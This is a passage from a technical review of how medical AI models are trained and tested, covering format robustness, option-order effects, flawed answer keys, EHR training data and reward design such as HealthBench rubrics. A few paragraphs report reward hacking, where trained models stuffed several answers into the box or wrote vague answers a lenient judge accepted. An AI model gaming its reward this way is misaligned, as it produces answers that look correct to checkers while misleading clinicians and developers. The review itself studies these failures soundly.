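The paper's first version, from September 2025, concluded that models trained with reinforcement learning handle unfamiliar formats better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. The January 2026 revision, titled *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*, reversed this conclusion. It found that supervised fine-tuning makes models behave more consistently across formats, while reinforcement learning often makes them more brittle, to a degree that depends strongly on the reward. The revision also introduced a measure of how reliably a model stays correct when the format changes. The 15 models scored between 35% and 100% on this measure.

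The scores from the first version could support either conclusion. Supervised fine-tuning was steadier when the training answers were letters or short texts. When they were lists, the fine-tuned model kept writing lists even when the prompt specified another format, and its short-text score fell to 1.2%. The supervised models also had the advantage of learning from the correct answers of a stronger teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model.

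The weakest result for reinforcement learning came from a loophole in the short-text training reward, which only checked whether the reference answer appeared somewhere in the reply. The model learned to put several answers in the box, which the judge model was instructed to penalise. This habit hurt performance even more in the list test, where single items often contained several answers and the score fell to 3.6%.

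### Rewards for ranked lists

A ranked list resembles a differential diagnosis, the set of possible causes a doctor considers before settling on one. Taveekitworachai and colleagues argue that such a list is also safer than a single answer, because clinicians tend to over-rely on automated advice. They cite an experiment in which clinicians shown a wrong pneumonia diagnosis were more likely to adopt it.

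They trained one model with each of three rewards:

- **Any correct item:** 1 point if the reference answer appears anywhere in the list, and 0 otherwise.
- **Reciprocal rank:** 1/*r* points, where *r* is the position of the first correct item.
- **Judged reciprocal rank:** the same formula, but a judge model (GPT-4.1 mini) decides which items are correct, instead of a text match.

Suppose the reference answer is "*Chlamydia trachomatis*" and the model lists gonorrhoea, chlamydial urethritis and *Chlamydia trachomatis*, in that order. The first reward gives this list 1 point. Reciprocal rank gives it 1/3, because only the third item matches the reference text. A sensible judge would also accept the second item, "chlamydial urethritis", so the judged reward would be 1/2.

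| Reward | Right answer in list | Mean reciprocal rank | Average position of right answer | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.0% | 33.1% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Any correct item | 56.6% | 40.3% | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Reciprocal rank | 61.6% | 44.9% | 2.1 | 17.0 |
| Judged reciprocal rank | 60.9% | 48.7% | 1.6 | 4.5 |

All three rewards made the lists longer. None of them penalises extra items at the end of a list, even the one based on reciprocal rank. The judge may have kept lists short because it accepts different wordings. With text matching, listing both "chlamydial infection" and "C. trachomatis" raises the chance that one of them matches the reference.

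The exact list lengths depend heavily on the starting model, so they shouldn't be given much weight. When the researchers applied the first two rewards to Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B, OpenThinker3 and m1, the lists averaged more than 700 items. Much of this was probably repetition by models that had become less likely to stop. Qwen3-4B's lists included the right answer 71.6% of the time, compared with 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose lists averaged 3.4 items. These two scores measure quite different things, because a list of 700 suggestions is too long for a doctor to use. The researchers also describe a version of the reward that penalises length.

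AlphaMed was the exception. Further training with the any-correct-item reward raised its list score from 19.3% to 57.3% without producing very long lists, and the model kept its ability to answer with option letters. This suggests that training on option letters before lists may be more stable than starting with lists.

Results with the judged reward depended on the judge model and its prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the trained model's short-text score was 43.2% instead of 30.4%, while its list score barely changed. With a simpler judging prompt, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 48.7% to 26.2%, because the model had learned to write vague or grouped answers that the judge accepted.

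Scoring against a single reference answer can also miss other valid answers in a list. The researchers compared the lists their judged-reward model wrote for 1,149 MedQA questions with a version of MedQA in which experts had marked every valid answer. By exact text match, 233 lists contained the original reference answer, and another 43 lacked it but contained a different valid answer.

### Edits that should not change the answer

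Even a change as small as reversing two answer options can alter a model's accuracy. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that interpret medical images, comparing MedGemma 4B with its starting model, Gemma 3 4B, and LLaVA-Med with the general-purpose LLaVA. The pneumonia test used 50 chest X-rays with the disease and 50 without. MedGemma classified 56% correctly when "Pneumonia" was option A and "No pneumonia" was option B, and 75% when the order was reversed.

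McLaughlin and colleagues also report F1, so each model's answers can be estimated from the two scores. MedGemma recognised only about 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases in the original order and about 25 with the order reversed, with no false alarms either time. LLaVA favoured the second option even more strongly. It never chose "Pneumonia" when that was option A, but chose it for roughly two thirds of the images when it was option B.

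Other changes of wording had effects of a similar size. This is the percentage of X-rays that each model classified correctly:

| Question | Gemma | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A) Pneumonia, B) No pneumonia | 56 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| A) No pneumonia, B) Pneumonia | 52 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Is this image normal? | 56 | 70 | 55 | 50 |
| Is this image abnormal? | 51 | 68 | 50 | 50 |
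| Does it contain pneumonia? | 15 | 72 | 64 | 50 |
| The same, with a list of signs to consider | 41 | 76 | 55 | 50 |

LLaVA-Med's accuracy was 50% in both formats because it gave every image the same diagnosis within each format, and half the images showed pneumonia. Its F1 scores show that it always answered "No pneumonia" when given lettered options and always answered yes when asked whether the image contained pneumonia.

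Gemma scored 15% mostly because it refused to answer. It gave no definite answer for 84 of the 100 images when asked simply whether they showed pneumonia, but for only six when given lettered options. So the benefit of MedGemma's medical training could be 57 points or nothing, depending on the wording. Across all four diseases in the study, MedGemma was right 68% of the time when the prompt asked for a one-word answer and 36% when it didn't, mainly because it refused more often without that instruction.

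A sample answer in the instructions can also influence text models. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, found that models favoured the letter an earlier benchmark had used to illustrate the format. When they removed the sample and, where possible, restricted the output to valid answers, Meditron3-70B's average rose from 16.8%, which is below chance on these five-option questions, to 55.8%. Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 42.9% to 63.1%, while the much larger Qwen3.5-122B stayed at about 75%. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

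Purkayastha and colleagues tested whether a patient's race and sex change a model's answer. They used the same six models and 150 MedQA questions as in their test of minimal changes to a case, and put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of each question. The six versions of the phrase combined two sexes with three ethnic groups. The model's answer differed from its answer without the phrase in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

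This figure probably overstates the effect of race and sex. The added sentence used the patient's age if the case opened with one in the expected form, and 45 otherwise, so one question described a 45-year-old white male and then a 25-year-old woman. A model that changes its answer to a contradictory case isn't necessarily biased. The models also picked their words partly at random, so some answers would have changed without any edit. Repeating the unedited question and counting those changes would have given a baseline to subtract.

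The differences between models are more informative, because all six models received the same flawed prompts. MedGemma 27B was the most stable, with a reported change rate of 16.0%. The rate was 30% to 31% for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, GPT-4o mini and MiniMax M2.5, 48.7% for GLM-4.7 Flash and 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B. These rates average 36%, not 20.3%, so they may count the questions on which at least one of the six sentences changed the answer. The researchers could classify 68 of MedGemma's changes by direction, and 47 of those moved towards more aggressive care. No clinician checked that classification.

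### Replacing the right option with "None of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a short paper in JAMA Network Open, made an edit that does change which option is right. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the results, and 68 questions for which this was now the right choice went into the test. Six models answered both versions with a prompt to reason step by step:

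| Model | Original | Edited | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The middle three rows may be in the wrong order. They follow the paper's table, but the paper's text reports drops of 26.5 points for GPT-4o, 33.8 for Claude and 36.8 for Gemini. In both versions, the two models with trained reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least.

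Bedi, Jiang and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the case should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed, so they read the drop as a sign of pattern matching. The most natural objection is that "none of the above" makes an odd test item for people as well as models.

A good deal of evidence supports that objection. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. That is a bigger drop than DeepSeek-R1's or o3-mini's, although the tests were different. Replacing the correct answer with this option can also make a question ambiguous. One of the paper's examples asks for the name of an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. Without "a fetus" among the options, "an embryo" becomes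 a reasonable answer. Medical examinations often ask for the *most appropriate* next step, so the second-best option may be defensible when the best is removed. The clinician's check should have removed the worst cases, but one reviewer's judgement is a weak safeguard.

The wording of the correct option also affects scores. Tam and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on questions from MMLU, a general examination benchmark. It scored 37.6% when the correct option read "Answer not found" and 47.6% when that option read "None of the above". The two phrases have the same meaning, so reasoning about the subject can't explain the ten-point difference.

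Still, the option does not simply confuse models. When it replaced a wrong answer, the 28 models tested ranked almost exactly as they did on the ordinary questions. When it replaced the right answer, scores typically fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Scores fell least on mathematics, perhaps because one can calculate the answer and then see that it isn't listed. A clinician who forms a diagnosis before looking at the options could do the same, so the drop suggests that models rely on comparing the options with one another.

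Training can remove much of the drop, but it can also lower scores on questions where "None of the above" is wrong. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with this option, using pairs of right and wrong answers. Its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the option was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong, so part of the gain seems to come from choosing the option more readily. Lasik and colleagues saw the same tendency in MediPhi, the only one of their 21 models whose score on edited questions rose in either language. It improved by 3.8 points on the Polish questions because it chose "None of the answers is correct" too often. A fair test needs to include questions where the option is wrong, so that a model can't gain by always picking it.

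Newer models have the same problem. The best model in Lasik and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28 points on edited questions in English and 31 in Polish. Some of these questions required finding every correct answer or statement, which is harder than picking one, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the missing option. MedGemma 27B did worse, averaging 14.1% on the edited questions compared with 60.8% on the originals.

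Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, use a similar option as part of a stricter test. They present each question in seven versions:

- the original;
- with the right option always in position D;
- with no letters on the options;
- with Roman numerals instead of letters;
- with an instruction to select the three wrong options;
- with "None of the provided options" in place of the right one;
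- with no options at all.

GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B scored above 80% on most versions, but each answered fewer than two thirds of the questions correctly in all seven versions. This standard is demanding, because a model that got 90% right on every version, with errors unrelated across versions, would answer only 48% of the questions correctly in all seven. The medical models in the study were no more robust than the general-purpose ones.

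Cocchieri and colleagues also hid the questions and showed only the options. Some models still chose the right answer more than half the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They may have memorised the questions during training or learned patterns in how examiners write options. Either way, the options alone can raise a score, and replacing the correct option removes some of that help.

### Familiar cases with an unexpected answer

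Altering the case is a more natural way to change the right answer than altering the options. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote M-ARC, a set of 100 questions that each resemble a common examination question but contain a detail that rules out the usual answer. One describes a patient who takes an anticoagulant, which often leads to a brain bleed in examination questions, but who has no brain. In a question about taking blood pressure from an amputated limb, o1 proposed using a special forehead cuff that does not exist.

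Other questions include a laboratory value just past the usual treatment threshold and a reason why that threshold doesn't apply. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to seek more information.

Five physicians averaged 66%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%, and most other models scored lower. Medalpaca and two Meditron models scored close to zero, worse than random guessing. Kim and colleagues attribute these scores to rambling replies, so the scores probably reflect a failure to answer in the required form more than inflexible thinking.

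The questions are deliberately artificial, and the researchers say doctors are unlikely to meet such cases. They are also hard for people. For 20 of the questions, most of the physicians gave the wrong answer, and the physicians averaged 36% on those 20, compared with 51% for DeepSeek-R1. The low scores could reflect faulty questions, although three other physicians had reviewed the set, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic flaw in the eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and most of the physicians clearly missed.

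A bigger weakness is that the questions have no ordinary versions for comparison. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues could compare each edited question with its original, but nobody knows how o1 would have done on the same blood pressure question about a patient with an intact arm. The low scores may therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as the models' inflexibility. The models also date from 2024 and January 2025. The Medmarks suite has since tested newer models on the questions. But Grok 4's score swung by 11 points when the options were shuffled, so a gap of that size between two models means little unless both were tested with the options in several orders.

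Purkayastha and colleagues tested the same ability in reverse when they had models rewrite a case to make another option correct, since the model has to know which detail would change the answer. Of the 672 failed attempts, 57% made a plausible change that left the answer as it was, 26% changed too much of the case, and 15% only restated the new answer. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but produced a valid change for only 10%. Pairs of cases written by clinicians, differing in one finding that changes the right answer, would test this more directly. The model would only have to answer both versions, and its answers could be marked with an ordinary answer key.

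## How much annotated data each kind of training needs

Clinicians would have to write such pairs of cases, and their time is also the scarcest resource for producing training data. The training method determines how much of their time a developer needs. Continued pretraining needs only raw text, supervised fine-tuning needs correct outputs or worked reasoning, and a multiple-choice reward needs an answer key. A rubric reward needs criteria for a good answer, which are expensive when physicians write them.

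Rewarding each step of the reasoning takes even more expert time. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning with deliberately inserted errors, 86 physicians checked 14,982 candidate items, and a second physician reviewed nearly every annotation. The flawed chains of reasoning average 9.6 steps, so a physician has to make nearly ten judgements per chain, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one correct answer.

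### Words, examples and tasks

Ferrazzi and colleagues assembled training data in English, Spanish and Italian to compare three of these methods:

| Method | Each training example | Words in total |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Raw medical text | 2,400 million |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the tasks | Input and output | 4 million |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning | Question, reasoning and answer | 46 million |

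Computation rises in proportion to the amount of data, so continued pretraining takes about 600 times as much computation as fine-tuning on the tasks. The paper reports the amounts of data collected, which may be more or less than a model needs. It is a thesis proposal, so it offers hypotheses, such as that fine-tuning on the tasks uses data most efficiently, but no comparative results yet. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

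Word counts say little about labour. The raw text needed no labels, whereas annotators had to mark every disease or drug in many of the task examples. Such examples are scarce:

| Task | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Question answering | about 191,000 |
| Finding diseases, drugs and other items in text | 6,144 |
| Linking items, such as a drug and its dose | 1,098 |
| Filling in case report forms | 531 |
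| Marking claims and premises in an argument | 434 |

More than 95% of the examples are question answering, mostly from MedMCQA. Most datasets for finding items in text have 200 to 700 training examples each. Counting examples somewhat exaggerates the gap, since one clinical note can contain many labelled items and an exam question has only one answer. Still, the imbalance is large enough that Ferrazzi and colleagues plan to use only 1,000 training questions each from MedQA and MedMCQA, so that the models don't learn only to answer questions.

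### When reinforcement learning needs worked examples first

An answer key is enough for reinforcement learning only if the model sometimes gets the answer right. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Wu and Sun, 2025) tests this on tasks based on electronic health records (EHRs). Its method, EHRMIND, trains a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with GRPO, either directly or after a warm-up of supervised fine-tuning on worked examples.

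They started with MedCalc-Bench, in which the model calculates a score or value from a patient note. Reinforcement learning used 10,053 questions with answers, and the warm-up used about 2,000 questions with the dataset's own step-by-step solutions. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Type of calculation | Starting model | RL alone | Warm-up alone | Warm-up, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
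| Physical measurements | 15.8 | 86.3 | 49.2 | 81.3 |
| Laboratory values | 8.9 | 38.8 | 30.9 | 55.7 |
| Dates | 1.7 | 35.0 | 55.0 | 53.3 |
| Diagnosis | 8.3 | 35.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| Risk | 7.9 | 19.6 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| Severity | 8.8 | 7.5 | 16.3 | 18.8 |
| Dose conversion | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| All questions | 9.7 | 41.3 | 37.8 | 52.0 |

The problem is clearest in dose conversion. To convert a dose of cortisone into prednisolone, the model has to know the conversion factor. Given twelve attempts, the starting model found the right answer to only 3.4% of these training questions, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward. The worked examples supplied the factors, and accuracy rose to 75%.

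Across the seven types, Pass@12 before training strongly predicted the gain from reinforcement learning alone (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit). But the correlation rests on only seven data points, and the types also differed in how many training questions they had, with 160 on dose conversion and 4,836 on physical measurements. The number of questions can't fully explain the gains, because accuracy on dates rose by 33 points with only 240 training questions.

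The warm-up helps only with knowledge in its examples. Eight of the twelve risk formulas in the test never appeared in training, and o3-mini did clearly better on those eight.

The second task was to decide whether a patient was eligible for a clinical trial, excluded from it or irrelevant to it. Lucky guesses inflate Pass@12 when there are only three possible answers, so Lin and colleagues used a stricter measure that requires at least six right answers out of twelve and little variation among the answers. The starting model met this standard on 42% of the "excluded" cases, 3% of the "irrelevant" ones and none of the "eligible" ones.

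Reinforcement learning alone raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each label) from 26.4% to 55.4%, and adding a warm-up with 2,998 examples of reasoning by GPT-4o raised it to 63.1%. Consistent with the rule, the model trained without the warm-up almost stopped using the label "irrelevant", and its F1 on that label fell from 29.3 to 0.5. But F1 on "eligible" rose from 4.1 to 63.8 without the warm-up, even though the starting model had passed none of those cases. So the stricter measure can underestimate what reinforcement learning can achieve, since the model needs only an occasional right answer to start learning.

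The third task was to predict from Stanford hospital records whether a patient would receive a particular diagnosis for the first time within a year. Here the warm-up used only 304 to 402 examples per disease, again with reasoning by GPT-4o. The last three columns show balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50:

| Disease | Strict Pass@12 before training | Starting model | RL alone | Warm-up, then RL |
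|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 46% | 54.8 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| Heart attack | 27% | 45.5 | 68.2 | 67.4 |
| High blood pressure | 20% | 48.8 | 60.4 | 65.5 |
| High blood lipids | 11% | 45.8 | 59.9 | 62.5 |

The warm-up improved balanced accuracy only for the two diseases with the lowest Pass@12. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone wrote much shorter explanations than the warmed-up models, and GPT-4o preferred the warmed-up models' reasoning for all four diseases. But GPT-4o had also written the warm-up examples, so it may have favoured reasoning that resembled its own.

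### Training directly on patient records

Hospital records already contain many of the answers a developer needs, because they show what happened to the patient next. Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-R1*, used such records from the MIMIC-IV database to train models with 1.7, 8 and 72 billion parameters. They cut each record at some point, gave the model up to 24 hours of earlier events, and had it predict, for example, which tests the doctors ordered next or whether the patient died within a set period. This produced 3.5 million input–output pairs for 42 tasks without any new labelling.

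Another 300,000 examples include reasoning, which the developers generated in three steps:

1. A program finds items in the patient's history that occur together with the right answer more than five times as often as chance would predict.
2. It searches UMLS, a large database of medical terms and their relations, for a chain of links between each item and the answer.
3. GPT-4o receives the history, the links and the right answer, and writes reasoning that leads to the answer. It leaves out any part of the answer that it can't derive, and the developers discard the example if less than 70% remains.

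Medical experts rated how well 100 of these explanations supported the answer, and the average score was above 4 out of 5. GPT-4o's explanations scored lower without the links. But GPT-4o had the answer before it wrote each explanation, so the explanation may be plausible without being the reason the doctor ordered the test.

After fine-tuning on both sets, the models went through reinforcement learning with only 500 examples per task. On 24 tasks that ask for the next decision, the largest model reached an F1 of 0.674, compared with 0.354 for its starting model, Qwen2.5-72B, and 0.316 for GPT-4o. The general-purpose models chose from a list of up to 100 candidates that included the right ones, while EHR-R1 had no list but had learned the hospital's labels in training. On 18 risk predictions, EHR-R1 had an AUROC of 0.952 and Qwen3-235B 0.825. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a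 patient who had the event above one who didn't.)

Training on the plain pairs, without any reasoning data, raised the smallest model's F1 on the decision tasks from 0.162 to 0.506. The full training, with written reasoning at test time, raised it to 0.544, so the plain pairs accounted for about 90% of the gain.

These tests used other patients from the same hospital, and EHR-R1's lead was smaller elsewhere. On a cleaner set of MIMIC-IV cases with four possible diseases, EHR-R1 scored 0.891 and DeepSeek-R1 0.884. On Stanford's records, Liao and colleagues gave the smallest EHR-R1 and the model it was trained from up to 128 labelled examples per task. With all 128, EHR-R1 averaged an AUROC of 0.747 and the starting model 0.600. With fewer than 16, the gap was modest, so a new hospital would probably still need some labelled cases of its own. As with MR-Bench, the labels record what doctors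 did, which was not always the best choice.

### Errors in the answer keys

Answer keys can be wrong, and some questions have no answer. A physician who reviewed samples from four common datasets for Warner and colleagues found many badly formed questions. One reads "Blockers are indicated in" and lists phobia, schizophrenia, anxiety and mania as options. It presumably means beta-blockers. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) describes a question about the nerve used in chewing. The question's key gives the glossopharyngeal nerve, but the right answer is the trigeminal nerve, which is also an option. Google had US primary care physicians relabel the MedQA test questions for *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024). According to Ren and colleagues, the relabelling revealed missing information, wrong keys and ambiguous questions.

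Under GRPO, a wrong answer key does the most damage when the model nearly always gives the right answer. Suppose the key for the chewing question wrongly lists the glossopharyngeal nerve, and seven of eight replies give the trigeminal nerve while one gives the glossopharyngeal. The wrong reply gets an advantage of +2.65 and each right one gets −0.38. If all eight give the trigeminal nerve, every advantage is zero and the wrong key does no harm.

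In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) measured how faulty labels affect training. They examined MedCalc-Bench, whose developers had used GPT-4 to extract the values from each note and scripts to calculate the answers. In one case, GPT-4 appears to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, a script counted part of a coma score twice.

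Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer five times, with web search and a code interpreter but without the original label. They estimate that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels are wrong or impossible to calculate from the note. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases themselves, and agreed with the new label in 37 and with the original in 10.

The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions, one with the original labels and one with the new labels. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4% on the physicians' 50 cases, and the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9%. These cases were among the most disputed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary ones. The gap was about 9 points on 887 test questions scored against the new labels, and about one point on MedQA and two later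 versions of MedCalc-Bench.

These errors also cast doubt on EHRMIND's lead over o3-mini on MedCalc-Bench (52.0% to 46.4%), because Lin and colleagues trained and tested their model on the original labels. EHRMIND could learn to reproduce a faulty script's answer and get credit for it, while o3-mini would lose a point for calculating correctly. Ye and colleagues found that the original labels understated the accuracy of newer frontier models by 16 to 23 points. The comparison between EHRMIND's own versions is less affected, because they all learned from the same dataset.

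### Synthetic data in place of experts

GPT-4 introduced many of the errors in MedCalc-Bench, and a newer model with better tools found many of them. Synthetic data can therefore be useful, but someone has to check it. Having Gemini repeat the calculation five times is only a partial check, because it may misread a scoring rule the same way each time. Even modest changes to good questions can introduce errors. When Zuo and colleagues reworded questions and added options for MedXpertQA, expert reviewers found 399 text questions with options that didn't apply and 73 with inconsistent information.

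*MedGR2* (Zhi, Guo and Li, 2026) automates most of the checking for questions about medical images. Gemini 2.0 Flash writes a question and an explained answer for each image, and a reward model (a model trained to score answers) filters out the poor ones. The reward model was trained on radiologists' reports (scored 10), the same reports with some words replaced by synonyms (6) or phrases deleted at random (0), and irrelevant or invented answers (−6). It was also trained on 2,000 preferences supplied by GPT-4o.

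A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the original answers of OmniMedVQA, a set of questions about medical images, scored 81.3% on the dataset's test questions. With the filtered synthetic data it scored 85.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised the score to 87.5%. Training on the 2,000 best-rated examples gave better results than training on 11,000 unfiltered ones.

However, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The baseline's scores on six of the eight kinds of image match a smaller model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The final model's overall score of 87.5% is also hard to explain, because its eight scores average only 79.5% and it scored 65.0% on MRI, the most common kind of image in the training data. On ultrasound it scored 46.5%, below its starting model's 50.5%.

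The filter may also miss the most dangerous errors. Most of its training examples teach it to distinguish intact reports from damaged or irrelevant ones, and a fluent report that puts a tumour in the wrong lung resembles an intact one. If Gemini and GPT-4o make the same error, neither the generator nor the filter will remove it. Zhi and colleagues add a check against the reference answer during reinforcement learning, but for synthetic questions Gemini also wrote that answer.

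### What "no annotation" means

AlphaMed needed no written reasoning, but examiners had written the cases, options and answer key for its training questions. Its starting model had also been trained on earlier data to follow instructions. "No annotation" here means the developer didn't have to pay for new annotation. EHR-R1's 3.5 million pairs didn't require paid annotation either, because hospital staff had recorded the answers while treating patients.

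A hospital that wants a model to fill in its own case report forms has no existing answers to train it on, because no examiner has written them and staff recorded the findings in free text. Someone would have to read the notes and complete a set of forms by hand before a program could reward the model for matching them. Testing whether the model needs worked examples before this reward training also takes labelled cases. Lin and colleagues used 100 per disease to measure Pass@12.

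## Rewards for open-ended medical answers

A developer can score a multiple-choice answer or a completed form by comparing it with a correct version. But a patient who asks what to do about painful urination needs several sentences of advice, which doctors could word in many acceptable ways. To train a model on such questions, the developer needs another way to score its replies.

### Exact matching and word overlap

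Taveekitworachai and colleagues found that exact matching is too strict even for short answers. When the answer is a paragraph of advice, almost no reply would match the reference, so GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

Measures of word overlap give partial credit. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many of the reply's words and short phrases also appear in a reference answer, and lowers the score of replies shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Neither measures meaning. If the reference is "The patient should not receive steroids", the reply "The patient should receive steroids" has a ROUGE-L score of 0.91 because it contains five of the six words in the right order. "Avoid steroids" gives the right advice but scores 0.25.

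BLEU penalises short answers especially heavily. *Med-U1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference answer is a full sentence stating that a fetus at term weighs about six times as much as the placenta. The model answered with only the ratio and got a BLEU score of 0.01.

### A judge model with a reference answer

A judge model can match answers that have the same meaning but different wording. HuatuoGPT-o1's developers turned examination questions into open-ended problems with one known answer each, and used a language model to check whether each reply agreed with that answer. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, HuatuoGPT-o1 was first trained on written reasoning based on multiple-choice questions, and then with reinforcement learning using PPO.

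*CURE-MED* (Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 13 languages, including Amharic, Yoruba and Swahili. GPT-4o drafted multiple-choice questions from MedlinePlus, a US government health website. The researchers dropped any question that three small models all answered correctly, and GPT-4o converted the rest to open-ended form. Native speakers and medical experts (physicians, advanced medical students and doctoral students in nursing) then checked all 15,774 questions.

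During training, GPT-4.1 compared each reply with the reference answer and scored it from 0 to 1, with partial credit for clinically valid reasoning. The reward also included a point for replying in the question's language and a point for using the required format, each with its own weight. After supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 54.4% of the test questions correctly, compared with 29.6% for its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B. It replied in the right language 85.2% of the time, up from 25.4%. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scored 46.9% on accuracy, but it had not trained on questions from this collection.

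This method needs questions with a single right answer, so Onyame and colleagues had GPT-4o flag questions with several valid answers for removal. That excludes much of what patients ask. A single reference answer also omits most of what makes advice good or bad. If the reference for the man with painful urination is "chlamydia", a judge that checks only for agreement would accept a reply that names chlamydia but recommends the wrong drug.

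### A different reward for each kind of output

A developer can also keep program-based checks, which take little compute, and choose a suitable one for each task. Med-U1 does this for three kinds of output. For multiple-choice questions, a program compares option letters. For calculations, numbers have to fall within an allowed range, while dates and durations such as "17 weeks" have to match character by character. For free text, the program averages ROUGE-L with an exact-match score and counts the answer as correct if the average is above a threshold of 50 out of 100. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Following the required format earns another point, and breaking it loses one. An optional term rewards reasoning that is close to the length the user requested.

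Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on a mixture of these tasks and compared it with supervised fine-tuning. All scores are out of 100:

| Test | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Med-U1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA (option letters) | 8.2 | 12.7 | 17.7 |
| EHRNoteQA (option letters, patient records) | 39.1 | 42.5 | 52.9 |
| MedCalc-Bench (numbers and dates) | 22.7 | 43.3 | 57.6 |
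| Free text, exact-match score | 60.6 | 63.4 | 73.1 |
| Free text, ROUGE-L | 20.0 | 25.3 | 39.2 |

The improvement on calculations is the most convincing, because a number is right or wrong however the model words its answer (although many of MedCalc-Bench's original labels are faulty). The free-text results are harder to interpret because the test used the same two measures as the reward, so part of the gain may come from learning to phrase answers like the references. HuatuoGPT-o1 scored only 21.9 for exact match, even though these questions come from its own training collection. The "exact-match" score probably counts matching words. It can't be the usual all-or-nothing kind, because an answer identical to the reference would also get a perfect ROUGE-L score, so the ROUGE-L average could not be lower than the exact-match average, as it is here.

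### HealthBench's criteria

A rubric replaces the single reference answer with a list of things a good reply should or shouldn't contain. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The work took 11 months, and the physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation.

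Each criterion describes one feature of a reply and carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria cover desirable content, such as advice to seek emergency care, and negative ones cover errors and harmful advice. The criteria assess five qualities: accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication and instruction following. GPT-4.1 checks the reply against each criterion separately and decides only whether the reply meets it. The physicians determine the criteria and their point values.

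The score is the sum of the positive and negative points for the criteria a reply meets, divided by the total positive points available. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) use the same formula as a training reward in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, but raise any negative score to zero.

OpenAI later added HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks based on clinicians' own conversations with a model. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected them from 15,079 conversations covering 26 specialties, and cautions that OpenAI also sells some of the models the benchmark ranks. At least three physicians reviewed each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The benchmark's scores include a correction for response length.

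### Scoring one reply

Suppose the man with painful urination describes all his symptoms and asks what he should do. A physician might write these four criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that he probably has a sexually transmitted infection and needs a test | +7 |
| Says that his girlfriend needs a test too | +5 |
| Advises him not to have sex until treatment is finished | +3 |
| Recommends steroids | −8 |

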